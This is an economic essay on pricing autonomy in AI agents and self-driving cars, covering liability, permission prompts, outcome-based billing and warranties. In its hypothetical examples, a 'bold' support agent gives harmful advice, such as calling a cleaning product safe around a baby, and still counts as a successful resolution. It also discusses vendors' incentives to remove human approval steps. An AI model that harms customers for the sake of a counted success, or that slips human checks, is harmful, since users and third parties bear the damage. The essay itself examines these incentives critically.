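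Microsoft's higher charges were mostly for acting rather than answering, and an action cost the same five credits (5 cents) whether a person was chatting with the agent or an email had triggered it. Suppose an agent writes one reply to a customer's question. If the customer types the question into a chat window, the company pays 2 cents. If an email triggers the agent, the company pays 5 cents for the trigger and 2 for the reply, which is more than three times as much. If the job also takes ten actions, the totals are 52 and 57 cents.

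OpenAI has brought this kind of background work into its business plans. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced shared agents that run in the cloud and keep working when the team is away. Enterprise customers can also try dots at no extra cost until 13 January 2027, according to Ortiz. The end date suggests that OpenAI expects to make money from dots later.

### An attended session and an unattended run

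The example below shows how a vendor can earn more from autonomy without putting a price on it. No Code MBA's *Claude Pricing 2026* lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $10 per million output tokens, which it writes. How many tokens a coding agent uses varies a lot from one task to the next, so the other figures here are invented:

- The agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 in each hour it works. At the list price, that costs the customer $4 plus $1, or $5 an hour.
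- In an attended half-hour session, the agent spends half the time waiting while the user reads and approves its actions.
- In an unattended six-hour run, it never waits.
- Running the model costs the vendor 40% of the list price, or $2 an hour.

| | Attended half hour | Unattended six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time the agent works | 15 minutes | 6 hours |
| Tokens read | 500,000 | 12 million |
| Tokens written | 25,000 | 600,000 |
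| Customer pays, at usage-based prices | $1.25 | $30 |
| Vendor's running cost | $0.50 | $12 |
| Vendor keeps, at usage-based prices | $0.75 | $18 |
| Effect on the vendor under a flat fee | Loses $0.50 | Loses $12 |

The unattended run brings the vendor 24 times as much revenue. It lasts 12 times as long, and it earns twice as much per hour because the agent doesn't stop to wait for permission. Removing the permission prompts would therefore double the vendor's revenue even from a half-hour session.

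The difference becomes large over a month. Anthropic charges Enterprise customers $20 a seat plus usage. A developer who ran one attended session on each of 20 working days would cost the customer $45. If the developer also left the agent running for six hours on each of those nights, the bill would be $645, with no line item for autonomy.

A flat fee reverses the incentive. A vendor that charges *F* a month and spends *c* on each hour of the agent's work has *F* − *ch* left after *h* hours. At $20 a month and $2 an hour, the vendor breaks even at ten hours, which would cover 40 attended sessions but not two unattended runs. The vendor therefore gains if customers keep stopping the agent to check its work, and its only financial reason to remove permission prompts is to attract or keep subscribers.

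Vendors cap the usage that a flat fee covers. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that from December 2026 the Plus, Pro and Business plans each have a single token allowance for ChatGPT and Codex. Quick chat answers don't count toward it. A subscriber who runs out can wait, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits. Claude's paid individual plans also let subscribers buy more usage.

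Below the cap, each extra hour of unattended work costs the vendor money. Once the customer reaches the cap, the vendor can sell them a larger subscription or credits for more work. Whether the added costs or the added sales matter more depends on how many subscribers reach the cap and what they do then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes those numbers. The vendor also sets the cap. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that when OpenAI introduced a $500 plan in September 2026, it halved the Work and Codex usage included in the $200 plan. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributes the lower allowance to more efficient models.

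The example ignores discounts for text that the model has read before, which would lower costs especially for long runs. It also assumes that the customer finds a six-hour unattended run useful enough to repeat. If an agent goes wrong in the first hour and keeps going, the customer still pays for all six hours of tokens under a usage-based price.

### The $20,000 agent

In March 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was planning to charge $2,000 a month for an agent that could do the work of well-paid office staff, $10,000 for one that could develop software and $20,000 for one that could do PhD-level research. OpenAI would have been charging directly for autonomy, at higher prices than any carmaker has tried.

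OpenAI's most expensive listed plan for individuals is now $500 a month, one-fortieth of the highest figure. It offers a faster version of the company's model and more usage than the cheaper plans. Plans that cost far less also include an agent that codes or does research. OpenAI negotiates private contracts with large customers, so it may have sold something at the higher price without listing it.

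Large bills now come from token charges rather than plan prices. At the $5 an hour in the example, one agent working around the clock would cost about $3,650 a month, and six would cost almost $22,000, though a company could stop using them at any time. Competition may explain why plan prices stayed low. Meta sells a rival to dots, and Anthropic's top individual plan costs $200.

The table groups the main products by whether customers pay for autonomy directly or indirectly. A more expensive plan counts as a direct charge.

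| Product | Charge for autonomy | How the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January to July 2025 | Direct, bundled | Only on the $200 plan |
| Dots, September to December 2026 | Direct, bundled | Only on Pro and the higher business plans |
| Dots on Plus, since December 2026 | Mostly indirect | $20 a month, with a usage allowance |
| Claude scheduled tasks | Direct, bundled | Not on the free plan |
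| Claude Code auto mode, Enterprise and API | Indirect | Longer runs use more tokens |
| Claude Code auto mode, Pro, Max and Ultra | None below the usage limit, indirect above it | Bigger plan or extra usage |
| Codex approval settings on paid plans | None below the usage limit, indirect above it | Bigger plan or credits |
| Devin, April 2025 | Indirect | Each unit of the agent's work |
| Agentforce, per-action price, 2025 | Indirect | Each action |
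| Copilot Studio, 2025 | Mostly indirect, with a small direct charge | Each action, including the trigger |

The direct charges are mostly temporary, and none prices autonomy separately from the rest of the plan. The indirect charges last longer and can grow much larger, but a customer would see them only as a higher usage bill.

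## The view that paid autonomy rewards risk

Critics of autonomous products worry that companies will remove human supervision before their machines can do without it. Charging more for autonomy could make this worse, because the company collects the extra money while other people bear much of the harm. Most researchers who have made parts of this argument write about autonomy in general, so applying their work to prices is usually an inference.

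Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system". They collected descriptions of agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and listed the values these descriptions appealed to, such as efficiency and privacy. They then reasoned about how giving an agent more decisions would affect each value. For example, an agent could combine individually harmless steps into something harmful, and anyone who hijacked it could reach the systems it is connected to. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer agents that leave a person some control.

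They did not measure how often agents cause harm and do not discuss pricing. They define their highest level by whether the agent can write and run new code, which a coding agent can do while its user approves every command, so that level is not the same as an unsupervised tier. But if risk does rise as users give up control, a vendor that charges more for greater autonomy earns more from its riskier product.

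Mitchell and colleagues also noted in early 2025 that companies had held off releasing agents that buy things on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. OpenAI's dots can now make purchases. Better safeguards, competition or the prospect of subscription revenue could explain the change.

### Who has to keep watching

A carmaker can charge more for a car that seems to need less watching. If its terms still require the driver to watch, the driver is likely to get much of the blame for a crash. The carmaker then gains by making the car seem more autonomous than it is, and is held responsible for only part of the harm when drivers believe it, stop watching and crash.

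In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman writes that carmakers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between Level 2 and Level 4. He also criticizes the sale of Level 2 systems as "freeing the driver from the driving task" when drivers still get the blame for not paying attention. The level depends on what the manufacturer intends, so a car that crosses the country unaided is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for a human supervisor. A company can therefore keep improving the automation, and raise the price, without taking over the driver's duty.

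Tesla promotes self-driving with an advertisement featuring a 93-year-old, but its fine print still requires that person to watch the road, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. The people who most need relief from driving may be the least able to supervise the car.

Tesla also has reasons beyond the monthly fee to find more subscribers. Musk's pay package is tied to subscriptions, according to *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives* (Lambert, 2026), which also reports that US renters can now book cars with the supervised system. Koopman notes that training given when a car is sold does not reach people who rent or borrow it.

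The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. French investigators found several causes, including the way the plane's systems gave the crew feedback, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that plane. Elish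 writes that "responsibility has not scaled accordingly" as computers have taken over more of the flying. US rules hold the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

An experiment about car accidents supports the same conclusion. According to *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, researchers asked almost 5,000 people about accidents in which both the human driver and the car had made mistakes. The respondents blamed the human more.

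Tesla took a similar position after Walter Huang died in a Model X in California in 2018. The opinion article *Unsafe At Any Level* quotes the company's statement that "the fundamental premise of both moral and legal liability is a broken promise". Tesla said it had broken none, because Huang knew the system was imperfect. It also said the crash could only have happened if he was not watching the road.

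Elish writes about public blame, which can differ from legal liability. Blame could still affect a seller's incentives, since a company loses fewer customers after a crash if they think the driver caused it. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, raise the legal version of this worry in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023). They warn that the complexity of shared driving could create "an overbroad liability shield", which might leave victims uncompensated when the computer does something that would be negligent in a human driver.

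The user may be liable for a crash even when the car does not need watching. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), Widen and Koopman describe an automated car that runs a red light and causes a fatal crash. A court might hold the person in the driver's seat criminally liable. In *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, a podcast from the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, a speaker discussed a legal theory that would make owners liable for any crash after they press the button that starts autonomous driving. The speaker called this the worst possible outcome for safety, because only the manufacturer or developer can make the system safer. If courts adopted the theory, the owner of a Cybercab could be liable for its crashes even though it has no steering wheel.

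But a seller can't always leave responsibility with the user. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that carmakers are probably wrong to say the driver is fully responsible when supervised automation fails. US product liability law already allows courts to divide responsibility, and carmakers have worked hard to win the public's trust in these features. Marketing that helps a company charge more could therefore also increase its share of the liability. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* notes that a verdict against Tesla rested partly on confusion over the name "Full Self-Driving".

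Relaxing supervision could also expose a company to more liability, as Electrek argues about Tesla's move away from monitoring drivers. Public blame doesn't always fall on the operator, either. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and Elish notes that press coverage blamed the computer.

### Which buyers the seller listens to

Even if buyers care about safety, the price may not reflect how much they care. A company that charges everyone the same price has to pay attention to the marginal buyer, who would stop buying if the price rose any higher. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1975 that this causes a problem when a monopoly chooses its product's quality as well as its price, because the price does not show how much quality is worth to customers who would have bought anyway.

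Suppose a safety improvement costs *k* per customer and is worth *m* to the marginal buyer and *a* to the average buyer. The company can raise its price by only *m* without losing sales, so it makes the improvement only if *m* is greater than *k*. Its customers as a group would benefit whenever *a* is greater than *k*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is $50 a year, *a* is $150 and *k* is $80. With 100,000 customers, the improvement would bring in $5 million and cost $8 million, so the company leaves it out, even though it would be worth $15 million to its customers. This could happen with an unsupervised tier if the marginal buyer mainly wants to answer emails on the way to work, while others who have already decided to buy would pay much more for a backup sensor. The calculation also omits any benefit to pedestrians, because they aren't customers.

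However, the marginal buyer may be the one who worries most about safety. Enthusiasts often buy a new product first, and the people still deciding may be waiting for evidence that it won't crash. If *m* were $150 and *a* were $50, the company would make the improvement even though it cost more than it was worth to the average customer. Spence's argument therefore shows that price can be a poor guide to quality, but it doesn't show that companies will always provide too little safety.

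The argument also concerns a monopoly, whereas Tesla and the large AI companies have rivals. Sibly (2003) argues in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* that models of this type have described buyers' preferences incompletely. Applying these models to autonomy would require data on how much marginal and average buyers of an unsupervised tier value safety.

### Prompts that people pay to avoid

A seller can also get people to pay more for a better product by making the cheaper one worse. In 1990 IBM introduced a laser printer that was cheaper than its regular model and half as fast. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), the two were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) explains that manufacturers may do this to charge customers different prices. The slow printer attracted new buyers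 without drawing away those who would pay for speed.

Permission prompts could serve the same purpose. They take up users' time, so a vendor could make them more frequent or tedious than safety requires and charge customers to avoid them. This use of the theory is an inference, but *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) analyzes a close parallel, the grocery coupon. Shoppers have to spend time finding the coupon to get the discount, which puts off people whose time is worth more.

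McAfee also works out when it is profitable to sell a damaged version of a product alongside the full one. Let *v* be what a customer would pay for the full version, *λ(v)* what the same customer would pay for the damaged version, and *c* the cost of supplying either. Adding the damaged version is profitable if (*λ(v)* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, near the price the seller would charge for the full version alone. This means the damage has to remove a larger share of the value above cost for customers who would pay more for the full version.

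Suppose a vendor has two potential customers for a coding agent that costs nothing to run. These are their invented monthly values:

| | Hobbyist | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Value without permission prompts | $30 | $100 |
| Value with permission prompts | $25 | $40 |

If the vendor sells only the version without prompts, it earns the most by charging $100 and selling only to the professional. It could add a version with prompts for $25, but the professional would then be $15 better off buying that one. To prevent this, the vendor has to cut the price of the version without prompts to $85. It now collects $110 from the two customers, $10 more than before.

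The result depends on how much the prompts bother each customer. If they reduced the product's value by one-sixth for both customers, the professional would value the version with prompts at about $83. The vendor would then have to cut the price of the full version to about $42 and would collect only $67 in total, less than it could make by selling one version.

The prompts in the first case serve the vendor's purpose just by annoying users. That annoyance could make supervision worse if it led more users to approve prompts out of habit. But the damaged version can also help customers. The professional pays $15 less than before, and the hobbyist can now afford the agent. Deneckere and McAfee say that damaging goods may make some people better off and nobody worse off. A fall in safety, however, could leave some people worse off.

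The theory fits current coding agents poorly, because Anthropic charges the same for Manual and auto mode on its main subscription plans, and vendors that charge by the token earn more when agents run without permission prompts. McAfee's model also assumes that the seller has market power. In a competitive market where both versions cost the same to supply, only the better one would survive. Unlike IBM's chips, a permission prompt can prevent harm, so frequent prompts don't by themselves show that a vendor is damaging its product. It would be stronger evidence if a vendor kept prompts it had found useless in its own tests and charged customers to remove them.

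Tesla's removal of free lane centering from new cars is a closer match because it made the cheaper version worse. But Tesla may have had other reasons for the change, and it did not make supervision itself more annoying.

### Harm to people outside the sale

A product can satisfy both its buyer and its seller and still injure someone else. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Elish notes that Uber's software had failed to recognize her and that the car, a Volvo, had its own safety features off while that software was running. The pedestrian had no say in the software or the safety features. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an AI agent could also harm outsiders: with access to someone's phone conversations and social media, it could publish private details about other people without their consent.

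Uber's car was a test vehicle, so nobody had paid for less supervision. More recently, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a privately owned Tesla killed a man after it crossed a highway median with driver assistance on. "Driver assistance" here covers both the paid system and the lane centering that Tesla used to include for free. Its being on does not prove that it caused the crash.

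Suppose 100,000 subscribers would each pay at most $2,400 a year more for an unsupervised tier, and the vendor charges that much. The price matches the $200-a-month difference between Tesla's two subscriptions, but the other figures are invented. The tier brings in $240 million a year and costs nothing extra to run. If the vendor releases it now, it will cause $300 million of harm a year, all to third parties, so society loses $60 million a year.

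Let *s* be the vendor's liability share. It gains from the release if

240 − 300*s* > 0,

which means that *s* has to be below 240/300, or 80%. With a share of 50%, the vendor pays $150 million and keeps $90 million. At a share of 100%, it would lose the same $60 million as society, which is why some people propose full liability as the remedy.

The price affects the vendor's decision even if the danger stays the same. The table assumes that all 100,000 subscribers buy at each price.

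| Extra price per year | Revenue | Vendor gains if its share is below | Vendor's result at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $240 million | 80% | Gains $90 million |
| $1,200 | $120 million | 40% | Loses $30 million |
| $600 | $60 million | 20% | Loses $90 million |

Society loses $60 million in every row, because the price only changes how the benefit is split between the vendor and its subscribers. At a 50% share, only the vendor charging $2,400 has a financial reason to release the tier now. This is the clearest case for the view that charging for autonomy rewards risk, although in practice the vendor might also lose subscribers after a serious crash.

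A lower price could also increase the harm by attracting more customers. In the example, the tier causes $3,000 of harm per subscriber, and the threshold is the price divided by that figure. At $1,200, the threshold would be 40% however many people subscribed, but doubling the number of subscribers from 100,000 to 200,000 would raise total harm from $300 million to $600 million. A high price makes a vendor more willing to release a dangerous product but may also limit how many people use it. Giving the tier away would not protect pedestrians if the vendor had another reason to release it, such as selling more cars.

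The most serious problem with the example is that it ignores the crashes the system prevents. If the unsupervised tier also prevented $100 million a year of harm that its subscribers would have caused by driving themselves, society would gain $40 million a year from the release. Preventing anything above $60 million of harm a year is enough to reverse the original result. Elish does not oppose automation, and notes that it has made flying much safer overall.

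How much harm the system prevents depends on which human drivers it replaces. In written testimony to Congress, Koopman (2023) noted that average US crash figures include drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, and cars too old to have good safety features. Subscribers with new cars may already be safer than that average. If the tier prevents only $40 million of the harm their own driving would have caused, releasing it would still cost society $20 million a year.

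## The view that paid autonomy supports safety

Charging more for autonomy can also give a company reasons to make its product safer. The extra revenue can pay for testing, a high price means fewer people use the first version, and customers who pay every month can cancel if they stop trusting the product. Some vendors charge only when their agent succeeds. One is Intercom, which sells Fin, an agent that answers its clients' customers. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's Dave Lynch argues that charging this way "aligns our pricing with our users' success".

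Revenue alone doesn't make a company spend more on safety, since the company could pay the money out to shareholders instead. The argument works only if making the product safer raises revenue by more than the safety work costs.

### A smaller first release

OpenAI cited safety when it first offered its Operator agent only to people who paid $200 a month. Having fewer users means less harm while the company is still finding faults. In the earlier hypothetical example, an unsupervised tier did $3,000 of harm a year per subscriber. If a high price limited that tier to 10,000 subscribers instead of 100,000, it would do $15 million of harm in its first six months instead of $150 million.

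But a rare fault may not show up in a small group. Suppose a fault causes, on average, one serious accident in every 10,000 months of use. The chance of seeing at least one accident in six months is 45% with 1,000 subscribers and over 99% with 10,000.

A company could also limit exposure without a high price by inviting a fixed number of users or restricting where the product works. It could then choose users who are likely to be careful. A high price has the advantage of earning the company money during the trial, but this also gives it a reason to start the trial before the product is ready.

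### Why a supplier would pay for safety

Tsoy works out when an AI company would spend money to prevent accidents that it never has to pay for. The paper's example is a group of competing travel agencies that use the same supplier's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation. The companies act in this order:

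1. The supplier decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the supplier over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Everyone maximizes profit and anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backward from the last one. Let *n* be the supplier's safety training and *k* an agency's own. The agency's cost per unit sold, before the supplier's fee, is

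*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents before anyone adds safety training. The number *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the supplier's general training carries over to the agency's work.

A safer AI lowers the agencies' costs, so they will pay more for it. If they pay by subscription, which in this model means a fixed sum plus the running cost, the supplier gets a fraction *φ* of what each agency gains from using the AI. The fraction depends on the supplier's bargaining power. Because the supplier shares in these gains, it invests in safety even though it bears no liability.

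The supplier's investment doesn't always prevent accidents, though. Each agency has a target level of safety, and trains only enough to make up the difference between that target and what the supplier provides. If the target is 100 and the supplier raises its contribution from 60 to 80, the agency cuts its own from 40 to 20. This saves the agency money, but customers are no safer. They become safer only once the supplier contributes more than 100 by itself, which is more likely when it has many clients, because one round of training benefits them all.

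The supplier may also invest too little in training, because it keeps only part of the gain. Suppose that *φ* is 0.5 and that more training would cost the supplier $12 million and save each of two agencies $10 million on its own training. The industry would be $8 million better off, but the supplier would collect only $10 million in higher fees, so it does not invest. With four agencies, it would collect $20 million and invest. The two agencies would together be willing to pay more for the extra training, but each bargains separately, and only after the supplier has decided how much to train.

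Competition among the agencies, however, generally leads them to train more than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

Tsoy finds that the supplier invests more under subscriptions than under token fees. A token fee raises an agency's cost per sale, so the agency pays the fee and also loses business to its rivals, which leaves less for the supplier to extract. With two agencies and the same product similarity as in the earlier example (*γ* = 0.5), the supplier gets 94% as much from a safety improvement under a token fee as under a subscription. In the two-agency example, that is about $9.4 million instead of $10 million. But if the agencies still do some of their own training, they offset the difference, and total safety stays about the same. Subscriptions also lead to more use, so accidents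 could still rise.

Tsoy's results also weaken the argument that income from autonomy pays for testing. If the AI saves agencies more labor, the supplier can charge more for it but has no reason to change its level of safety training. Competition from another supplier lowers the fee without reducing the training. The supplier trains more only if customers will pay more for a safer model. By the same reasoning, a carmaker that can charge $200 a month more because drivers want to read their email has no extra reason to test the car, unless better testing would raise that price or attract more buyers.

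Moving liability to the supplier might not help either. In an extension of the model with token fees, Tsoy splits the existing accident costs between the supplier and the agencies. The supplier passes its share on through higher fees, and safety investment stays the same. Adding new liability can increase investment, but it also makes the AI less profitable, which works against the increase.

None of this applies to catastrophes, because the model relies on accidents declining predictably as a company adds training data. A company can't count on that for a disaster that has never happened.

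### A charge for work that is hard to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose replacing flat fees with a charge each time the AI model runs, plus a liability premium that depends on how hard the task is to verify. Under a flat fee, a customer can give an agent far more work than anyone can check, and the vendor's risk grows while its revenue stays the same.

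Their formula for the amount of bad work that gets through is

(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of work the agents do, *s* is the fraction that people can afford to verify, and *τ* measures how well the agents' work matches what people intended. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a month, its user can check 800 of them, and *τ* is 0.95. About 10 bad tasks get through. If the agent does 2,000 tasks and the user still checks 800, the number rises to 60. Doubling the work has increased the harm sixfold.

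If each bad task does $50 of damage, the premium would have to rise from 50 cents to $1.50 per task. The customer would then pay more for leaving work unchecked, and a vendor that found a cheaper way to check the work could undercut its rivals. Catalini and colleagues argue that if customers won't pay enough to cover the liability, it is too early to expand that kind of work.

Paid autonomy supports safety only if the vendor pays for the harm its AI causes. If the contract leaves the damage to the customer, the premium is just extra revenue from the vendor's riskiest work. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect spending on verification to collapse as liability approaches zero. They also warn of a "lemons market", in which buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, so careful vendors lose business to cheaper ones.

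Their argument about money is more favorable to high prices than Tsoy's. For verification, a company has to pay for staff and tools in advance and hold reserves against losses. A company that can't easily borrow could cover these costs with income from an autonomy tier. That income makes safety work affordable, but the company still needs a reason to do it.

### Paying only for success

Outcome-based pricing leaves the vendor with the cost of failed attempts, so the vendor profits from making its agent more reliable. Suppose an agent costs 50 cents per conversation to run and earns 99 cents for each one it resolves. If it resolves 40 out of 100 conversations, the vendor takes in $39.60 and loses $10.40. If it resolves 65, the vendor takes in $64.35 and earns a profit of $14.35.

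Intercom charges 99 cents for each query that Fin resolves. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that when the company chose that price, it expected each resolution to cost $1.21, so it stood to lose 22 cents on each one, though margins later improved. The same article cites a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

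Larger vendors have followed with outcome-based pricing. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could choose to pay OpenAI only for completed tasks, such as customer support conversations. In November 2026 the customer-service software company Zendesk announced its own outcome-based plan, according to クラウド Watch's *Zendesk、ビジネス成果に直結する「Outcome AIプラットフォーム」を発表* (2026).

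The vendor often decides what counts as success. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out Intercom's rules:

| What happens | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | Yes |
| The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Yes, even if the customer was frustrated |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | No, it cancels the charge |
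| The customer asks for a person | Usually not |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply | No |
| Fin hands over to a person because the business set it up to do so | Yes |

Intercom usually doesn't charge for a query if the customer asks Fin for a person. There is an exception when a business has Fin collect information before passing the customer on. If the customer asks for a person but stops replying before the handoff, Intercom counts the query as resolved and charges for it.

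Intercom has charged for planned handovers since March 2026, when it began billing for "outcomes" instead of only for resolutions. A business can now have Fin gather the details of a disputed payment and leave the decision to an employee, and Intercom earns the same 99 cents as if Fin had settled the dispute. This removes one financial reason to keep people out of such decisions. Intercom still earns nothing when a customer unexpectedly asks for a person, so it has a reason to make Fin keep trying.

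Zendesk, by contrast, waits 72 hours for the customer to follow up, then has a language model judge from the conversation whether the request was resolved. In May 2026 the company said it charged only for resolutions that a separate AI model had confirmed. This should catch some cases in which the customer gave up. One customer wrote on Zendesk's support site that under an earlier test, which required only 72 hours of silence, about 30% of roughly 100 tickets marked as resolved were not. This is a single, undated complaint, but it shows how much the definition of a resolution can matter. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

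Buyers can look for failures themselves, but Info-Tech Research Group notes that most contact centers review only a small share of their conversations.

### When a harmful answer counts as a success

Suppose Fin wrongly tells a customer that a cleaning product is safe to use around a baby, and the customer replies "thanks". Under Intercom's rules, this is a confirmed resolution, with no deduction for harm. Zendesk's check could also miss the mistake, since the model judges the text of the conversation and the harm happens later.

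Even if the vendor refunded its fee for every harmful answer, the penalty would be small. Compare two versions of an agent over 100,000 conversations, at 99 cents per resolution and with invented rates:

| | Cautious version | Bold version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations counted as resolved | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| Harmful ones among them | 100 | 1,000 |
| Revenue | $59,400 | $69,300 |

The bold version earns $9,900 more and harms 900 more people. If both versions cost the same to run, the vendor will prefer the cautious one only if each additional harmful conversation costs it more than $11, which is far more than a 99-cent refund.

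A broader definition of success could capture more of the harm. Salesforce has begun signing contracts based on the revenue its agents bring in or the costs they save, according to 董 in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*. If bad advice drives customers away, the business's revenue falls and so does Salesforce's fee. But it is harder to tell what caused a change in revenue than whether a conversation ended. The payments company Stripe has warned that better sales may come from a marketing campaign or the time of year, and that customers may dispute the vendor's claim to have caused them. Neither type of contract covers harm to people outside the business unless they complain, sue or stop buying.

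### Warranties

A warranty can signal quality that buyers cannot see. The economists Michael Spence (1977) and Sanford Grossman (1981) analyzed this effect. Promising to pay for failures costs a seller less if its product rarely fails. Suppose two vendors each promise $10,000 per failure, and one vendor's product fails 1% of its customers a year while the other's fails 5%. The promise costs the first vendor $100 per customer and the second $500. If buyers will pay $300 more for a product with the warranty, only the first vendor gains by offering it. Grossman added that buyers may treat a missing warranty as a bad sign, which pushes sellers of good products to offer one.

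Some agent vendors now offer large guarantees. In *AI should earn its keep*, Wu (June 2026) announced that Cognition would give enterprise customers up to $10 million in usage credits if its coding agent, Devin, produced less value than they paid for. Cognition has an AI agent review each completed session, decide whether the output was useful and estimate how long an engineer would have taken to produce it. The company compared these estimates with those of its customers' engineers, but it still runs the test that determines whether it owes the credits.

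Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* describes two separate programs. Intercom offers new customers a refund of up to $1 million within 90 days if they are dissatisfied, and it promises certain large customers $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of their conversations. At the minimum size for the second program, 250,000 conversations a month, a 65% resolution rate would earn Intercom about $161,000 a month at list price. The promised $1 million equals about six months of those fees, so Intercom is risking a substantial amount on Fin's performance.

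Both guarantees signal productivity rather than safety. Wu mentions no deduction for code that leaks data after a customer has accepted it. Intercom's 65% target could even reward the bold agent in the example above, because harmful answers count toward it if they satisfy customers. To signal safety, a guarantee would have to pay out when the agent does harm, and a third party that buyers trust would have to decide when that has happened.

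### Subscribers who cancel

In the earlier invented example, a vendor with a 50% liability share takes in $240 million a year from an unsupervised tier, pays $150 million for harm and gains $90 million by releasing it early, provided that nobody cancels. If the vendor expects to lose a fraction *x* of the revenue to cancellations, its result in millions of dollars is

240(1 − *x*) − 150.

This is negative when *x* is above 90/240, or 37.5%. Expected cancellations above that level would deter the release even though the vendor pays for only half of the harm.

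The calculation assumes that the harm stays the same when subscribers leave. That could be true if one large failure causes most of the harm and then drives people away. If the harm instead comes from many separate accidents, it falls with each subscriber who leaves. The vendor loses that person's $2,400 but saves $1,500 in liability, so cancellations reduce its gain but never turn it into a loss.

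The vendor might still delay release to protect its other products. Suppose it also makes $240 million a year in profit from a supervised tier and would lose the same fraction of subscribers from both tiers. Early release would then no longer pay once about 27% of subscribers cancelled, even if each cancellation reduced the harm. A start-up with no other products would have less reason to delay.

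Subscribers also have to learn about a failure and blame the product for it. Suppose a serious failure is certain to happen, 80% of subscribers hear about it, and half of those blame the vendor. If everyone who blamed the vendor canceled immediately, it would lose 40% of its revenue, barely more than the 37.5% needed to offset the gain from early release when the harm stays the same. If only a quarter of them canceled, the vendor would lose 10%, or $24 million, and still gain $66 million from the early release. For cars, half may be too high an estimate, because people tend to blame the driver.

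Reputation probably deters carmakers more than it deters vendors of AI agents. A fatal crash happens at a known time and place, and police and reporters investigate it, whereas an agent's mistake may go unnoticed in a database for months. Catalini and colleagues note that companies discount such harm because it arrives late, is spread over many people and at first falls on others.

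## The view that liability matters more than price

Economists who study accident law look first at who has to pay for the harm. On this view, the price of an autonomy tier mostly reflects incentives that liability and regulation have already set. A vendor that has to pay for crashes will charge more to cover them, so a high price may result from strict liability rather than be a reward for taking risks.

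### When it makes no difference who is liable

If buyers know the risks, a product can turn out equally safe whether the law makes the buyer or the seller pay for accidents. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, explains this neutrality result and cites Hamada (1976), in *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability*, for it. Let *p* be the cost of making the product without safety features, *s* the amount spent on safety, *r*(*s*) the chance of an accident and *L* the buyer's loss if one happens. The buyer's total expected cost, or "full price", is

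*P* = *p* + *s* + *r*(*s*)*L*.

The reasoning has three steps:

1. If buyers bear the loss, they pay *p* + *s* for the product and expect to lose *r*(*s*)*L* later. Informed buyers choose the product with the lowest total.
2. Competing sellers therefore have to make the total as low as possible. They add safety features until another dollar spent prevents only a dollar of expected loss.
3. If the seller is liable instead, it charges the whole of *P* up front. It still has to make the total as low as possible, so it chooses the same *s*.

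Suppose driving software costs $1,000 to supply and a crash costs the buyer $100,000. A $300 backup sensor cuts the chance of a crash from 2% to 1%, which saves $1,000 in expected losses. If buyers bear the loss, they pay $1,300 for the software with the sensor and expect to lose another $1,000. If the seller is liable, buyers pay $2,300 and expect to lose nothing. The seller fits the sensor in both cases, so the $1,000 difference in price doesn't reflect a difference in safety.

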